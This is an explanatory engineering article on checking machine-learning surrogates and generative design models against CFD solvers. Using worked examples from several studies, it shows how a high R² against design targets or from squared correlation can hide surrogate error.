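# Checking machine-learning surrogates against CFD: why a high R² against design targets does not show physical accuracy

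## CFD solvers, surrogate models and generated designs

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) is the calculation of fluid flow by computer. An engineer describes a shape, such as a wing, a compressor blade or a cooling plate, and the conditions around it. A program called a CFD solver then calculates the fluid's pressure and velocity from the equations of motion. Makers of aircraft, cars and engines use CFD to compare designs before building them. Because each calculation needs a lot of computing, engineers now use machine-learning models before running the solver. Some of these models, called surrogates, predict the solver's result for a given shape in a fraction of the time. Others, called generative models, take the desired performance and return a shape that should achieve it.

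Some design systems combine a generative model with a surrogate. *TurboAgent* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. An engineer can type a request for a compressor that passes 15 kg of air per second, raises its pressure by a factor of 1.60 and has an efficiency of 0.88. The generative model proposes blades, and the surrogate predicts how each will perform. Across 130 generated blades, the predictions matched the requests with an R² above 0.99, where 1 means perfect agreement. This comparison did not use a CFD solver, so it does not show that the blades would perform as predicted. Du and colleagues wrote that the accuracy of the designs still needed validation by simulation.

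### What a solver computes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of air and water through conservation of mass and momentum in a viscous fluid. There is no known general formula for their solution, so a solver approximates the continuous flow numerically. The engineer divides the space around the shape into a mesh of small cells, and the solver computes one velocity and one pressure for each cell.

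Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra (2025), in *Fluid Intelligence*, write a CFD solver's task as a single equation, R(Q) = 0. Q is the list of all velocities and pressures, and R is the imbalance in each cell, for example the amount by which mass flowing in exceeds mass flowing out. The solver starts from a poor guess for Q, which makes R large. It then corrects Q in repeated rounds, called iterations, until R is close to zero.

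The amount of data a CFD solver outputs depends on the mesh. *Ground-Wing* (Cenzato, Karch and colleagues, 2026) simulates a wing modelled on the front of a Le Mans race car, running a few centimetres above the road. Its cells range from 875 mm down to 1.5 mm at the wing's surface, and one simulation has about 28 million of them. Few people need all 28 million pressures, so the last step is to add up the pressure and friction over the wing's surface, which gives the total force on it. Engineers call a force obtained this way an integrated quantity.

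Turbulence is the main complication. Fast flow past a solid body breaks up into eddies of many sizes, and a mesh fine enough to capture the smallest ones is impractical for most engineering shapes. Ashton and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for such a simulation grows roughly as the cube of the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity. Doubling the Reynolds number therefore multiplies the computation by about eight.

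Most design work avoids this by using the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) equations, which Ashton and colleagues call the industrial standard. RANS splits each quantity into a mean and a fluctuation, and the solver computes only the mean. Some effect of the fluctuations remains because the equations multiply velocities together. If a velocity alternates between 9 and 11 m/s, for example, its mean is 10 and the square of the mean is 100, but the mean of the squares is 101. Averaging leaves behind terms like this difference of 1, and the averaged equations contain no rule for computing them.

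A turbulence model supplies the rule, usually by treating the eddies as if they made the fluid more viscous and estimating the extra viscosity from the mean flow. Cenzato and colleagues used a model of this kind called k-ε, and Du and colleagues used one called SST. Two engineers who simulate the same wing on the same mesh with different turbulence models are solving different equations, and they will generally get different drag.

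### Convergence and cost

The residual is the imbalance that remains in the equations after an iteration. A simulation has converged when its equations hold to a set tolerance and its outputs have stopped changing. Choosing the tolerance and deciding when the outputs have stopped changing both involve judgement.

Groups set the convergence tolerance in different ways. NASA's *Convergence Monitoring*, part of the manual for its Wind-US solver, defines the residual as the change in the solution over one iteration. By default, the solver reports part of a mesh as converged once the largest residual there has dropped by a factor of ten thousand. The manual warns that this can happen too early. A bad starting guess produces large initial residuals, and if they start at 100, the run stops at 0.01, whereas a run that started at 1 would continue to 0.0001. With complicated shapes, the residual may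 fall only a hundredfold and then level off. Other groups use an absolute threshold instead. *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design* (2026) requires the residual for its wings to fall below 10⁻¹⁰.

For engineering purposes, NASA recommends watching the quantity of interest, such as the drag. The High-Lift Prediction Workshop (HLPW), which compares solvers from many groups on the same aircraft shapes, has turned that advice into a numerical test. HLPW's *ICC and GCC* averages a force over the last 20%, 10% and 5% of the iterations. For a steady flow, the three averages must lie within 1% of each other, the force curve must be essentially flat, and its standard deviation over the last 20% must be below 1%. Passing means only that more iterations are unlikely to help. Some runs never pass, and researchers then have to decide how to count them.

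Engineers measure the computer time these simulations take in core-hours, where one core-hour is one processor core working for one hour. The simulations in *Airfoil2Vec* (2026) are at the low end. Each covers a two-dimensional wing section with 276,000 cells and took two cores about 48 minutes, or 1.6 core-hours. Simulating Du and colleagues' compressor rotor at a single operating point (one combination of rotational speed and exit pressure) took 30 cores half an hour, or 15 core-hours. The race-car wing took 320 cores 560 seconds, or about 50 core-hours.

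Any one of these runs is manageable, but the computing time adds up over many runs. Cenzato and colleagues used about 38,300 core-hours for 770 simulations, and checking 130 generated compressor blades at one operating point each would take roughly 1,950 core-hours. Du and colleagues' surrogate evaluates a blade in milliseconds.

### The quantities that engineers ask for

The main forces on a wing are lift, which acts at right angles to the oncoming flow, and drag, which acts along it. Race car wings produce lift that points downwards, called downforce. Engineers express lift and drag as coefficients so that they can compare a small model with a full-size aircraft. NASA's *Drag Coefficient* defines the drag coefficient as drag divided by ½ρV²A, where ρ is the density of the air, V is its speed and A is a reference area. The lift coefficient is lift divided by the same quantity. The lift-to-drag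 ratio is the amount of lift a wing produces per unit of drag.

Drag coefficients are small, and useful differences between them are smaller still, so aerodynamicists use the drag count, which Vassberg (2008) gives as 0.0001 of drag coefficient. A wing with a lift coefficient of 0.50 and a drag coefficient of 0.0250, or 250 counts, has a lift-to-drag ratio of 20. Reducing its drag by ten counts raises the ratio to 20.8. At the race-car wing's speed of 50 m/s, one count is about 0.15 newtons of drag per square metre of reference area.

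A compressor, by contrast, raises the pressure of the air that passes through it, usually ahead of the burner in a jet engine. Mass flow is the rate at which air passes through it, in kilograms per second. The pressure ratio is the total pressure at the exit divided by the total pressure at the entrance, according to NASA's introduction to compressors. Total pressure is the pressure the air would have if it came smoothly to rest.

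Isentropic efficiency is the work an ideal, loss-free compressor would need to reach a given pressure ratio, divided by the work the real compressor takes, and is always below 1. It has to be calculated from a solver's outputs. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) calculates it from the shaft torque, pressure ratio and mass flow in a rotor simulation.

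Small changes in a compressor's efficiency noticeably change the power it needs. An ideal compressor needs about 41.6 kJ to raise the pressure of one kilogram of air by a factor of 1.60 when the air enters at 288 K. At an efficiency of 0.88, a real compressor needs 47.3 kJ, which comes to about 709 kW at a flow rate of 15 kg/s. At 0.87, it needs about 717 kW, which is 8 kW more.

### How a surrogate learns from a solver

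A surrogate is trained on finished simulations. Each one pairs an input, the shape and sometimes the flow conditions, with the output that the solver computed. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs come close to the solver's. The trained model can then predict the output for a new shape without a mesh or iteration.

Surrogates differ in what they predict. Du and colleagues describe each blade by 21 numbers, seven each at the root, the middle and the tip, including angles, thickness and chord length (the distance from front edge to back edge). Their surrogate uses these to predict mass flow, pressure ratio and efficiency. The six surrogates that Cenzato and colleagues compared predict the pressure and friction at points all over the wing's surface. Lift and drag are then calculated by adding those up, as in the solver.

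A model can memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on them does not show how well it predicts new cases. Researchers therefore keep some simulations out of training as a test set and compare the surrogate's predictions with the solver's results on them. They usually set aside another portion, the validation set, for choosing the model's settings, so that the test set does not influence those choices.

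Most of the wings in *Ground-Wing* appear four times, at four heights above the road. For the main benchmark, Cenzato and colleagues split the data by wing shape, with 138 shapes for training, 18 for validation and 18 for testing, and kept all heights of a given wing in the same set. If they had split the simulations at random, a wing in the test set would often have also been in the training set, only a few centimetres higher or lower.

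Even so, those test wings come from the same family as the training wings, so a good score on them is weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Some test sets also include cases outside the training range. Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition*, describe a contest in which teams trained surrogates on just 103 airfoil simulations. The organisers tested the entries on 200 simulations from the same range of Reynolds numbers and 496 from outside it. The four prize-winning entries ran about 160 to 620 times faster than the solver.

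### How a generative model proposes a shape

*A New Paradigm for 3D Turbomachinery Design* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes surrogates as forward design, from shape to performance, and generative models as inverse design, from performance to shape. The inverse problem usually has many solutions, because quite different blades can have the same mass flow, pressure ratio and efficiency. A generative model suits this problem because it can return a different blade each time.

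Like Du and colleagues, they use a diffusion model. Du and colleagues train theirs by adding varying amounts of random noise to the 21 numbers that describe a known blade. Over many blades, a neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy numbers, the noise level and the blade's performance. To make a new design, the program starts from pure noise, gives the network the performance that the engineer wants, and removes the predicted noise step by step until a blade remains. This is called conditional generation because the requested performance, the design target, steers every step. Starting from different noise gives a different blade for the same target.

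That procedure doesn't calculate a flow. The model learns which blades go with which performance from its training data, so its results depend on the tool that produced the performance figures. That tool need not be a CFD solver. Geng and colleagues used a mean-line model, a much simpler calculation that follows the flow along one average path and estimates losses from empirical formulas. They chose it for speed, as a proof of concept. Their diffusion model therefore generates blades to match a requested efficiency as the mean-line model would compute it.

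### Four values for one blade

A single generated blade can have four different efficiency values. Suppose an engineer sets a design target of 0.880 before the blade exists. The surrogate predicts 0.879 for the generated blade, a solver run gives 0.872, and a rig test of the manufactured blade measures 0.865. These numbers are invented, but the same four values matter in every study of this kind: target, surrogate value, solver value and physical value. The difference between the surrogate value and the solver value is the fidelity gap. A solver check is a solver run on a generated design to see whether the predicted performance holds.

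Du and colleagues' R² above 0.99 compares design targets with surrogate values. A surrogate's score on a held-out test set compares surrogate values with solver values, normally for shapes that did not come from a generative model. Papers may describe either result as accuracy, so it helps to check which two sets of values a given score compares.

Engineers ultimately care about the physical value, which is also the hardest to get. Ashton and colleagues point out that a solver computes the flow everywhere, while an experiment measures it only where there are instruments, and some places, such as the underside of a car, are hard to observe. Wind tunnel walls and the mount holding the model also disturb the flow. On a road or in flight, the wind changes between runs, and two tests under seemingly identical conditions will not give exactly the same result.

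## Agreement with the design target is not agreement with the solver

An engineer who asks for a blade with an efficiency of 0.880 wants to know how far the proposed blade will fall from that figure. Until someone builds the blade, the solver gives the best available answer, so the number to look for is the solver value minus the target. Adding and subtracting the surrogate's value splits this number into two parts without changing it:

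solver − target = (solver − surrogate) + (surrogate − target)

The invented blade from the end of the previous section had a target of 0.880, a surrogate value of 0.879 and a solver value of 0.872, so it falls 0.008 short of its target. The surrogate's overestimate accounts for 0.007 of that shortfall. The generative model accounts for the other 0.001, because the blade was below target even by the surrogate's estimate.

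This is arithmetic, so it holds for any design and any surrogate. It is useful because surrogate − target takes almost no computation, while solver − surrogate requires a solver run. A plot of surrogate values against targets shows only surrogate − target, so it gives no information about the surrogate's own error.

The two parts can also cancel. If the surrogate had predicted 0.887 for this blade and the solver had given 0.880, the plot would show the blade missing its target by 0.007 when it had met the target exactly.

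### Inverting a wrong surrogate perfectly

Suppose a surrogate overpredicts every blade's efficiency by 0.01, and a generative model has learned to invert the surrogate perfectly. When an engineer requests an efficiency of 0.88, the model returns a blade for which the surrogate predicts 0.88 and the solver computes 0.87. If the engineer requests many blades, with targets spread evenly from 0.84 to 0.90, and plots the surrogate's predictions against the targets, every point lies on the diagonal and R² is exactly 1.

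The engineer runs the solver on all the blades. R² is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the reference values. Every blade misses its target by 0.01, so the mean squared error is 0.0001. The targets are spread evenly over an interval of width 0.06, so their variance is 0.06²/12, or 0.0003. R² is therefore 1 − 0.0001/0.0003, or 0.67. A wider range of targets would give a higher R² even if every blade still missed by 0.01.

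Improving the generative model would not help here, because the surrogate's prediction already equals the target for every blade. A bigger network, longer training or picking the best of a thousand candidates by their surrogate values would still leave each blade 0.01 short. A few solver runs would reveal the offset, and the engineer could then set the target to 0.89 to get 0.88. Real surrogates are harder to correct because their errors vary from blade to blade.

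Researchers who work on inverse problems, where the task is to recover a cause from its effects, call this kind of test an "inverse crime". To test a method for finding a material's properties from the waves it reflects, they often calculate the reflections from a made-up material with known properties and check whether the method recovers those properties. The mathematicians David Colton and Rainer Kress coined the term for using the same model to calculate the data and to invert them. *The inverse crime*, a 2004 paper, also applies it to models that are very nearly the same. A method can pass such a test even if the model is badly wrong about real materials, because the inversion cancels the error that the model introduced into the data.

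People who work on these problems still take precautions against errors that come from one particular numerical scheme. In *AdjointFlow* (2026), the training data for one set of wave-scattering problems came from an eighth-order scheme, and the test data came from fourth-order and sixth-order schemes, which make different numerical errors. For seismic imaging, training used a fourth-order scheme, and switching the test data to a second-order one made a negligible difference. This is a fairly light precaution, since all the schemes approximate the same equations and an error in the equations would go unnoticed.

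### Three comparisons on one set of compressor blades

Du and colleagues' compressor study shows the two parts separately, because they compared the targets with the surrogate's values and then ran the solver on the same blades.

Du and colleagues generated one blade for each of 100 random targets, which were combinations of mass flow, pressure ratio and efficiency that did not occur in the training data. They then generated ten more blades for each of three targets, those with the highest mass flow, the highest pressure ratio and the highest efficiency, for a total of 130.

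Their surrogate, which came from the group's earlier work, is a Transformer, the type of neural network also used in language models. It was trained on the same database as the generative model. The database contains variations on the rotor of a single prototype transonic compressor, in which the air moves faster than sound in some places.

AutoGrid5 built the mesh, and ANSYS CFX, a commercial solver, computed the flow. Air entered at standard atmospheric total pressure and temperature. A language model configured and launched the runs and collected the results. Six of the 130 runs failed to converge, which left 124 blades.

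The table gives R² for each pair of values. The last column gives the upper bound Du and colleagues report for nRMSE, the root-mean-square error divided by a scale such as the range of the data.

| Values compared | Mass flow | Pressure ratio | Efficiency | nRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and surrogate | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | below 2% |
| Target and solver | 0.9775 | 0.9795 | 0.9158 | below 9% |
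| Surrogate and solver | 0.9807 | 0.9824 | 0.9184 | below 8% |

Subtracting each R² from 1 gives the mean squared error as a fraction of the variance. For efficiency, this fraction is 0.0842 for the blades against their design targets and 0.0816 for the surrogate against the solver, so the surrogate's squared error is 97% as large as the blades'. For mass flow and pressure ratio, it is 86% as large. The two fractions may use slightly different variances, because one comparison plots the targets on the horizontal axis and the other plots the solver values, but with R² this high the variances must be close.

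Subtracting the surrogate's error leaves about 0.003 for each quantity, which is consistent with the R² above 0.99 between target and surrogate. Nearly all of the difference between these blades and their targets is surrogate error, which the plot of surrogate values against targets cannot show.

The generative model and the surrogate also appear to make the same errors. If their errors against the solver were unrelated, the two squared errors would add up to about 0.166 of the variance, and R² between target and surrogate for efficiency would be about 0.83. Du and colleagues found more than 0.99. So when the generative model produces a blade for a target efficiency of 0.88 and the solver gives a different value, the surrogate usually still predicts close to 0.88. The shared database is one likely reason. Another could be a difference between the solver runs in the database and the later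 ones, which would add the same error to both models.

In Du and colleagues' results section, the nRMSE is below 9% between target and solver and below 8% between surrogate and solver. The abstract, however, gives a single bound of 8% for agreement among targets, generated designs and CFD, and the conclusion repeats that bound for agreement between targets and simulation. The difference is small, but it means the surrogate's bound is reported for the generated blades.

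The abstract also reports that an optimiser raised a blade's efficiency by 1.61% and its pressure ratio by 3.02%. These gains come from a separate test, which began with a request for a blade that would reach an efficiency of 0.87 and a pressure ratio of 1.60 at a mass flow of 15 kg/s. The user then asked for more pressure and efficiency at the same mass flow. A language model that proposes new designs, a genetic algorithm and a particle swarm each searched for better blades, using the surrogate to evaluate candidates. The language model did best, and the reported gains are its result.

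If the gains are relative changes, they would raise the efficiency from 0.87 to about 0.884 and the pressure ratio from 1.60 to about 1.65. Du and colleagues give no solver values for the optimised blade in their account of this test, so the gains are differences between two surrogate values. The search could easily have found blades whose performance the surrogate overestimates.

In another of their tests, the system generated ten blades for a target mass flow of 15.2 kg/s, a pressure ratio of 1.62 and an efficiency of 0.88, ran the solver on them and picked the best four. The solver put the efficiencies of those four between 0.8736 and 0.8802. Their pressure ratios were all below the target, between 1.588 and 1.617. The largest efficiency miss among the four, 0.0064, is almost half of the 0.014 gain that the optimiser reported.

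### Scoring designs without a solver

Some studies evaluate their designs only with the surrogate. In *Generative Inverse Design*, Zamrai and Yusof (2025) looked for low-noise airfoils using 1,503 wind-tunnel measurements published by NASA. Each measurement has five inputs, including chord length, angle of attack and frequency, and one output, the sound level in decibels (dB).

Zamrai and Yusof trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses designs into a short code and learns to rebuild them from it. They then used it to generate 256 designs for a target level of 115.08 dB, which is quieter than about 90% of the training data. They called 241 of these designs valid because they stayed within the range of the data, give or take 5%.

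They considered simulating the designs infeasible, so they trained a neural network on all 1,503 measurements and used its predictions instead. For comparison, they took the best design from an earlier optimisation study, which had a true level of 103.38 dB. The network predicted 108.81 dB for that design, which is 5.43 dB too loud, or about three and a half times the true sound intensity. The network predicted levels below 108.81 dB for 186 of the 241 valid designs (77.2%), and the abstract describes them as having "superior performance".

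Using the same network on both sides of the comparison would cancel a constant error, just as the surrogate that overrates every blade by 0.01 still ranks them correctly. For that to work here, the network would have to be about 5.4 dB too high on the generated designs as well, and nobody measured its error on any of them.

Using the baseline's true level would lower the share. If the 241 predictions are normally distributed with the reported mean of 99.74 dB and standard deviation of 13.60 dB, about 60% of them fall below 103.38 dB. Even for those, the lower noise is only the network's prediction.

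The predictions themselves also look doubtful. Zamrai and Yusof asked for 115.08 dB, and the average design came out 15 dB quieter. Although less noise is desirable, an error that large means either the generative model or the network scoring it has not learned how these inputs determine noise. The best design has a predicted level of 74.83 dB, lower than any measurement in the dataset. This is 34 dB below the network's prediction for the baseline, or about 1/2,500 of the sound intensity.

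The choice of inputs adds to the doubt because one of them, frequency, is a property of the measured sound and not of the airfoil. A generated "design" can therefore have a lower predicted noise level just because its frequency is one at which airfoils make less noise.

Zamrai and Yusof acknowledge that the evaluation relies on a surrogate, and they call high-fidelity simulation a necessary next step before real-world use. However, they still describe the comparison as rigorous in their conclusion.

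Geng and colleagues went further and ran a solver on a single design. They checked the generated compressors with the same mean-line model that they used to calculate performance for the training data. If a compressor missed its requested pressure ratio or efficiency by more than 1%, the program discarded it and generated another, up to 100 times. The version that generates full three-dimensional blades needed 4.45 attempts on average. Its final error was 0.53% in pressure ratio and 0.42% in efficiency. These small errors are not very surprising, because the designs had to pass a 1% test by the same model.

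Geng and colleagues then simulated one of the accepted compressors in three dimensions, on a mesh of about four million cells. It missed its target by 2% in pressure ratio and 0.2% in efficiency. They consider this acceptable given the uncertainties of the two models, and for a proof of concept it may be. But the error in pressure ratio was twice the tolerance used to accept the compressor, and one compressor is weak evidence about the others.

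### The cost of checking

Researchers who skip the solver usually do so because simulations take a lot of computing time. In *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?*, Krüger, Materne and colleagues (2026) compared four methods for proposing designs for gas turbine combustors, the chambers where the fuel burns. Simulating one combustor takes about 96 core-hours.

Each method was trained on seven dataset sizes and tested on 1,000 targets at each size. Running the solver on all 28,000 resulting designs would take about 2.7 million core-hours. In a second test, each method generated 5,000 designs for each of 27 targets, and simulating those would take another 52 million core-hours.

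So they used surrogates. Their 1,295 simulated combustors each have six design parameters and three outputs:

- The unmixedness measures how unevenly the fuel and air have mixed, which affects the emission of nitrogen oxides.
- The relative pressure drop is the share of the pressure that the air loses on its way through.
- The growth rate describes sound waves in the chamber, and a positive value suggests that they could build up by themselves and make the combustion unstable.

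Krüger and colleagues trained one surrogate per output on 1,000 of the combustors and tested each on the other 295. They then used the surrogates to label 250,000 new designs and drew the training and test data for the four methods from those designs.

Treating the surrogate as the truth is a sensible way to test methods. Krüger and colleagues wanted to keep the surrogates' error out of the comparison, and this choice makes solver − surrogate zero by definition. The test then measures only how well the methods invert a known function.

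The term "true label values" refers to the surrogate's outputs, so a reader may mistake errors measured against them for errors of actual combustors. The table compares the surrogates' mean absolute error against the solver with the error of the best method, conditional flow matching, which turns random noise into designs step by step, as a diffusion model does.

| Output | Surrogate against solver | Best method against target, scored by surrogate |
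|---|---|---|
| Unmixedness | 0.0131 | 0.0029 |
| Relative pressure drop | 0.00014 | 0.00004 |
| Growth rate | 0.0251 | 0.0087 |

The surrogates' error is about three to four and a half times the error they predict for the generated designs. The difference between solver and target is the sum of two parts, solver − surrogate and surrogate − target, so its average size must lie between the difference and the sum of their average sizes. If the surrogate is as accurate on generated combustors as on the 295 it was tested on, the generated combustors miss their unmixedness targets by 0.0102 to 0.0160 on average, which is 3.5 to 5.5 times the 0.0029 in the benchmark.

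Some of the targets in the second test were small enough for the surrogate's error to matter. The lowest unmixedness Krüger and colleagues asked for was 0.02, and the surrogate's average error is about two thirds of that, although it may be smaller at the low end of the range. They also asked for combustors with a growth rate of exactly zero, the boundary between stable and unstable. With a typical surrogate error of 0.025, a combustor that the surrogate predicts to be barely stable could easily be unstable.

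Checking every design with the solver is impractical here, but a sample could be checked. Fifty solver runs on designs from the best method would take 4,800 core-hours, adding about 4% to the roughly 124,000 used for the original 1,295 simulations. Fifty designs would be enough to show whether the surrogate's error on generated combustors resembles its error on the held-out ones. Du and colleagues checked all 130 of their blades in less than half the computing time of those fifty runs, because each of their simulations takes far less.

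### Nine surrogates that agree

Surrogate scores can also support the narrower claim that one generative method meets its targets better than another. If the surrogate's error affects all methods about equally, their ranking is still correct even when the absolute scores are wrong.

In *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching*, de Campos, Krebs and Gottschalk (2026) compare their own version of flow matching with the standard one and with invertible neural networks, which can run in either direction, from design to performance or back. To measure what they call round-trip error, they generate a design for a target, compute the design's performance with another program, and take the squared difference between that performance and the target.

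Three of the five benchmarks have an exact formula for performance. One is a 128-layer optical coating, whose reflectance comes from multiplying one small matrix per layer. These benchmarks use no surrogate, so the round-trip error is the full difference between a design's performance and its target. The new method had the lowest round-trip error on all three, which is good evidence that it inverts functions better than the other two methods.

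The remaining benchmarks, the combustor data and a set of airfoil simulations called UniFoil, need learned surrogates. De Campos and colleagues checked in two ways whether the surrogates affected the ranking. In one, they added random noise to the surrogates' outputs, up to 20% of each output's standard deviation, and the ranking stayed the same on both datasets.

This check was very unlikely to change the ranking of the methods, because noise unrelated to the designs adds the same amount, on average, to every method's squared error. On the combustor data, the highest noise level raised the error of both the best and the worst method by 0.0014, from 0.00135 to 0.00275 and from 0.0186 to 0.0200. Real surrogate errors are dangerous because they depend on the design, so they can change the ranking.

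The other check, for UniFoil, is much better. De Campos and colleagues trained nine new surrogates (three network architectures with three random starting points each) and used all nine to score the same generated airfoils. The methods ranked in the same order with every surrogate. Their own method had an average error of 0.00175 (range 0.00167 to 0.00184 across the nine surrogates), invertible networks had 0.00405 (range 0.00311 to 0.00635), and standard flow matching had about 0.011 with every surrogate.

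The ranges do not overlap, and the surrogates' validation errors (0.000069 to 0.000086) are far smaller than the differences between the methods. The ranking is therefore unlikely to result from the choice of surrogate.

The nine surrogates cannot reveal an error they all share. All nine were trained on the same RANS simulations, and their validation data came from the same collection. Where the design space has few simulated airfoils, they all extrapolate from the same few examples and may well err in the same direction. The generative methods were trained on these simulations too, so they can learn the same errors, as the generative model and the surrogate apparently did in the compressor study.

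The three methods also propose different kinds of airfoil. By de Campos and colleagues' measure of diversity, the invertible networks' designs varied about eight times as much as the new method's. The nine surrogates also disagreed most about the invertible networks' airfoils, with the highest score about twice the lowest, which suggests that some of those airfoils lie where the data are sparse. The surrogates may therefore be more accurate for one method's designs than for another's, and an error they share could then favour one method.

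Comparing surrogates with one another can show where they disagree, but not an error they all share. If nine surrogates all overpredict a blade's efficiency by 0.01, give or take 0.001, their predictions agree closely but are all wrong by about 0.01. Training a tenth on the same data would probably not reveal this error, but running the solver on a few of the generated designs would.

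## What R² measures and what it hides

Papers on surrogates use R² for two different formulas. The formulas often give similar values, so the difference is easy to miss, but one of them is unaffected by errors that matter a lot to engineers.

### Two formulas with one name

The first is the coefficient of determination, here with the solver's values as the reference:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the solver values from their mean)

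Suppose the solver gives five blades efficiencies of 0.84, 0.85, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.88. Their mean is 0.86, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.001. A surrogate's prediction for each blade is 0.005 too high or too low, so its squared errors add up to 0.000125. R² is then 1 − 0.000125/0.001, or 0.875. A surrogate that predicted 0.86 for every blade would score 0, and one with a larger total squared error would score below 0. Despite its name, this R² isn't a squared quantity, and it has no lower limit.

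The other formula squares Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely the points on a plot of predicted against true values follow a straight line. An accurate surrogate's points lie on the diagonal, where the predicted value equals the true one. A squared correlation of 1 only requires that the points lie on some sloping line. Here are three bad surrogates for the same five blades:

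| What the surrogate does | Its predictions | Squared correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.02 to every blade | 0.86, 0.87, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 | 1 | −1 |
| Halves every difference from the mean | 0.85, 0.855, 0.86, 0.865, 0.87 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Reverses the order | 0.88, 0.87, 0.86, 0.85, 0.84 | 1 | −3 |

The last surrogate puts the worst blade on top, and its squared correlation is still perfect.

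A short calculation shows how the two formulas are related. The mean squared error is the square of the average error, b, plus the variance of the errors. If the predictions have standard deviation p and the true values have standard deviation t, the variance of the errors is p² + t² − 2rpt, which equals (p − rt)² + (1 − r²)t². Dividing everything by t² and subtracting from 1 gives

R² = r² − (b/t)² − (p/t − r)²

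The term with b penalizes a constant offset, and the last term penalizes predictions that spread out too much or too little. Both penalties are squares, so R² can never exceed the squared correlation. The gap between R² and the squared correlation is the part of the error that a straight-line correction of the predictions would remove.

Cenzato and colleagues report both values for the six surrogates that they trained on their race-car wings. These are the scores on the 71 test simulations:

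| Surrogate | Lift, squared correlation | Lift, R² | Drag, squared correlation | Drag, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| GeoTransolver | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| AeroJEPA | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| GAOT | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| DoMINO | 0.972 | 0.966 | 0.977 | 0.971 |
| X-MeshGraphNet | 0.961 | 0.898 | 0.904 | 0.897 |

Most of the pairs are close, so most of these surrogates' errors are scatter. The exception is X-MeshGraphNet on lift. Its squared error is 0.102 of the variance, and a straight-line correction would reduce that to 0.039, so about 62% of the error is systematic. Cenzato and colleagues describe its predictions as offset from the diagonal. Their plot also shows a tilt, because the model underestimates downforce for the wings that produce the most. A reader who saw only the 0.961 would think X-MeshGraphNet about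 as good as DoMINO.

AeroJEPA's drag predictions show a milder version of the same problem. Correcting them with a straight-line fit would raise R² only from 0.977 to 0.987, but it would remove over 40% of the squared error.

The squared correlation is a poor test on its own, but some groups combine it with a limit on the surrogate's error. Rincón, Amarloo and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive augmentation of Reynolds stress tensor models for secondary flow prediction*, adjusted a turbulence model to reproduce the swirling motion in a square duct. Their surrogate predicted each version's error relative to a much more detailed simulation, scaled so that the unmodified model's error is 1. They accepted a surrogate if its squared correlation was at least 0.8 and its root-mean-square error (RMSE) was at most 0.2. The RMSE limit would catch a large offset that the squared correlation misses.

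### The same error in a narrower field

R² divides the error by the spread of the designs, so it can change a lot while the surrogate stays exactly as accurate as it was. Suppose a surrogate's efficiency predictions have an RMSE of 0.005 wherever they are tested:

| Standard deviation of the test designs' efficiency | R² |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.75 |
| 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.0025 | −3 |

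A broad sample of blades, including some very poor ones, might have a spread like the one in the top row. A shortlist of good candidates, which is usually where the engineer needs help, could easily look like the fourth row, where the surrogate does no better than predicting the shortlist's average for every blade.

Rearranging the formula shows that the RMSE equals the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − R²). An R² of 0.99 therefore means a typical error of 10% of the designs' standard deviation, which is much larger than "99% accurate" would suggest. The error is 22% at an R² of 0.95 and 32% at 0.90. The surrogate of Du and colleagues has an R² of 0.918 against the solver for efficiency, so its typical error is about 29% of the standard deviation of the generated blades.

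Adding bad designs to the test set can raise R² without improving the surrogate. For example, a test set might contain 100 blades with a mean efficiency of 0.88 and 100 with a mean of 0.80, each group with a standard deviation of 0.005. A surrogate that only distinguishes the two groups, predicting 0.88 for every blade in one and 0.80 for every blade in the other, has an RMSE of 0.005. The variance of the combined set is 0.005² + 0.04² = 0.001625, so the overall R² is 0.985, even though R² is 0 within each group.

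This also makes it risky to compare R² between test sets. Besides the 71 simulations above, Cenzato and colleagues built a test set in which half of the wings have extremely high or low drag. The same error would give a higher R² on this set because its drag values are unusually spread out by design. They report percentage errors for this set, which avoids the problem.

### Hood panels that the surrogate cannot tell apart

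The example with two groups of blades is artificial, but something very similar happens with car hoods. In *KPI-Conditioned Generative Design of Automotive Hood Inner Panels*, Chavare (2026) trained a surrogate and a generative model on a public collection of simulated inner panels, the ribbed sheets under a car's hood. The key performance indicators (KPIs) are a panel's maximum stress, maximum deflection and mass. The simulations model bending metal, not airflow, but the argument also applies to CFD because it concerns only errors and spreads.

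The 9,479 panels belong to 104 families. Panels in the same family share a pattern of ribs and holes and differ only in dimensions. This table compares the surrogate's average error on test panels with the standard deviation within a family and the standard deviation between family averages, all as percentages of the quantity's value.

| Quantity | R² | Surrogate's average error | Spread within a family | Spread between families |
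|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum stress | 0.826 | 7.34% | 8.75% | 27.94% |
| Maximum deflection | 0.946 | 5.70% | 5.80% | 41.31% |
| Mass | 0.963 | 1.96% | 1.89% | 14.12% |

The R² values for deflection and mass are very high because the differences between families are three to seven times the differences within one. But Chavare's system picks the family in a separate step, before the generative model produces a panel. The surrogate then only has to distinguish between members of the same family, and its error is about as large as the differences between them.

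By a rough calculation, the surrogate adds little at that point. If the values within a family are approximately normally distributed, their average distance from the family's mean is about 0.8 standard deviations. Predicting the family mean for every panel, regardless of shape, would then give average errors of about 7.0% for stress, 4.6% for deflection and 1.5% for mass, all slightly lower than the surrogate's.

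These averages cover families whose spread in stress ranges from under 1% to almost 30%. Chavare calls a quantity resolvable in a family if its spread there is larger than the surrogate's average error. Stress is resolvable in 47 of the 104 families, all three quantities in 11, and none in 29.

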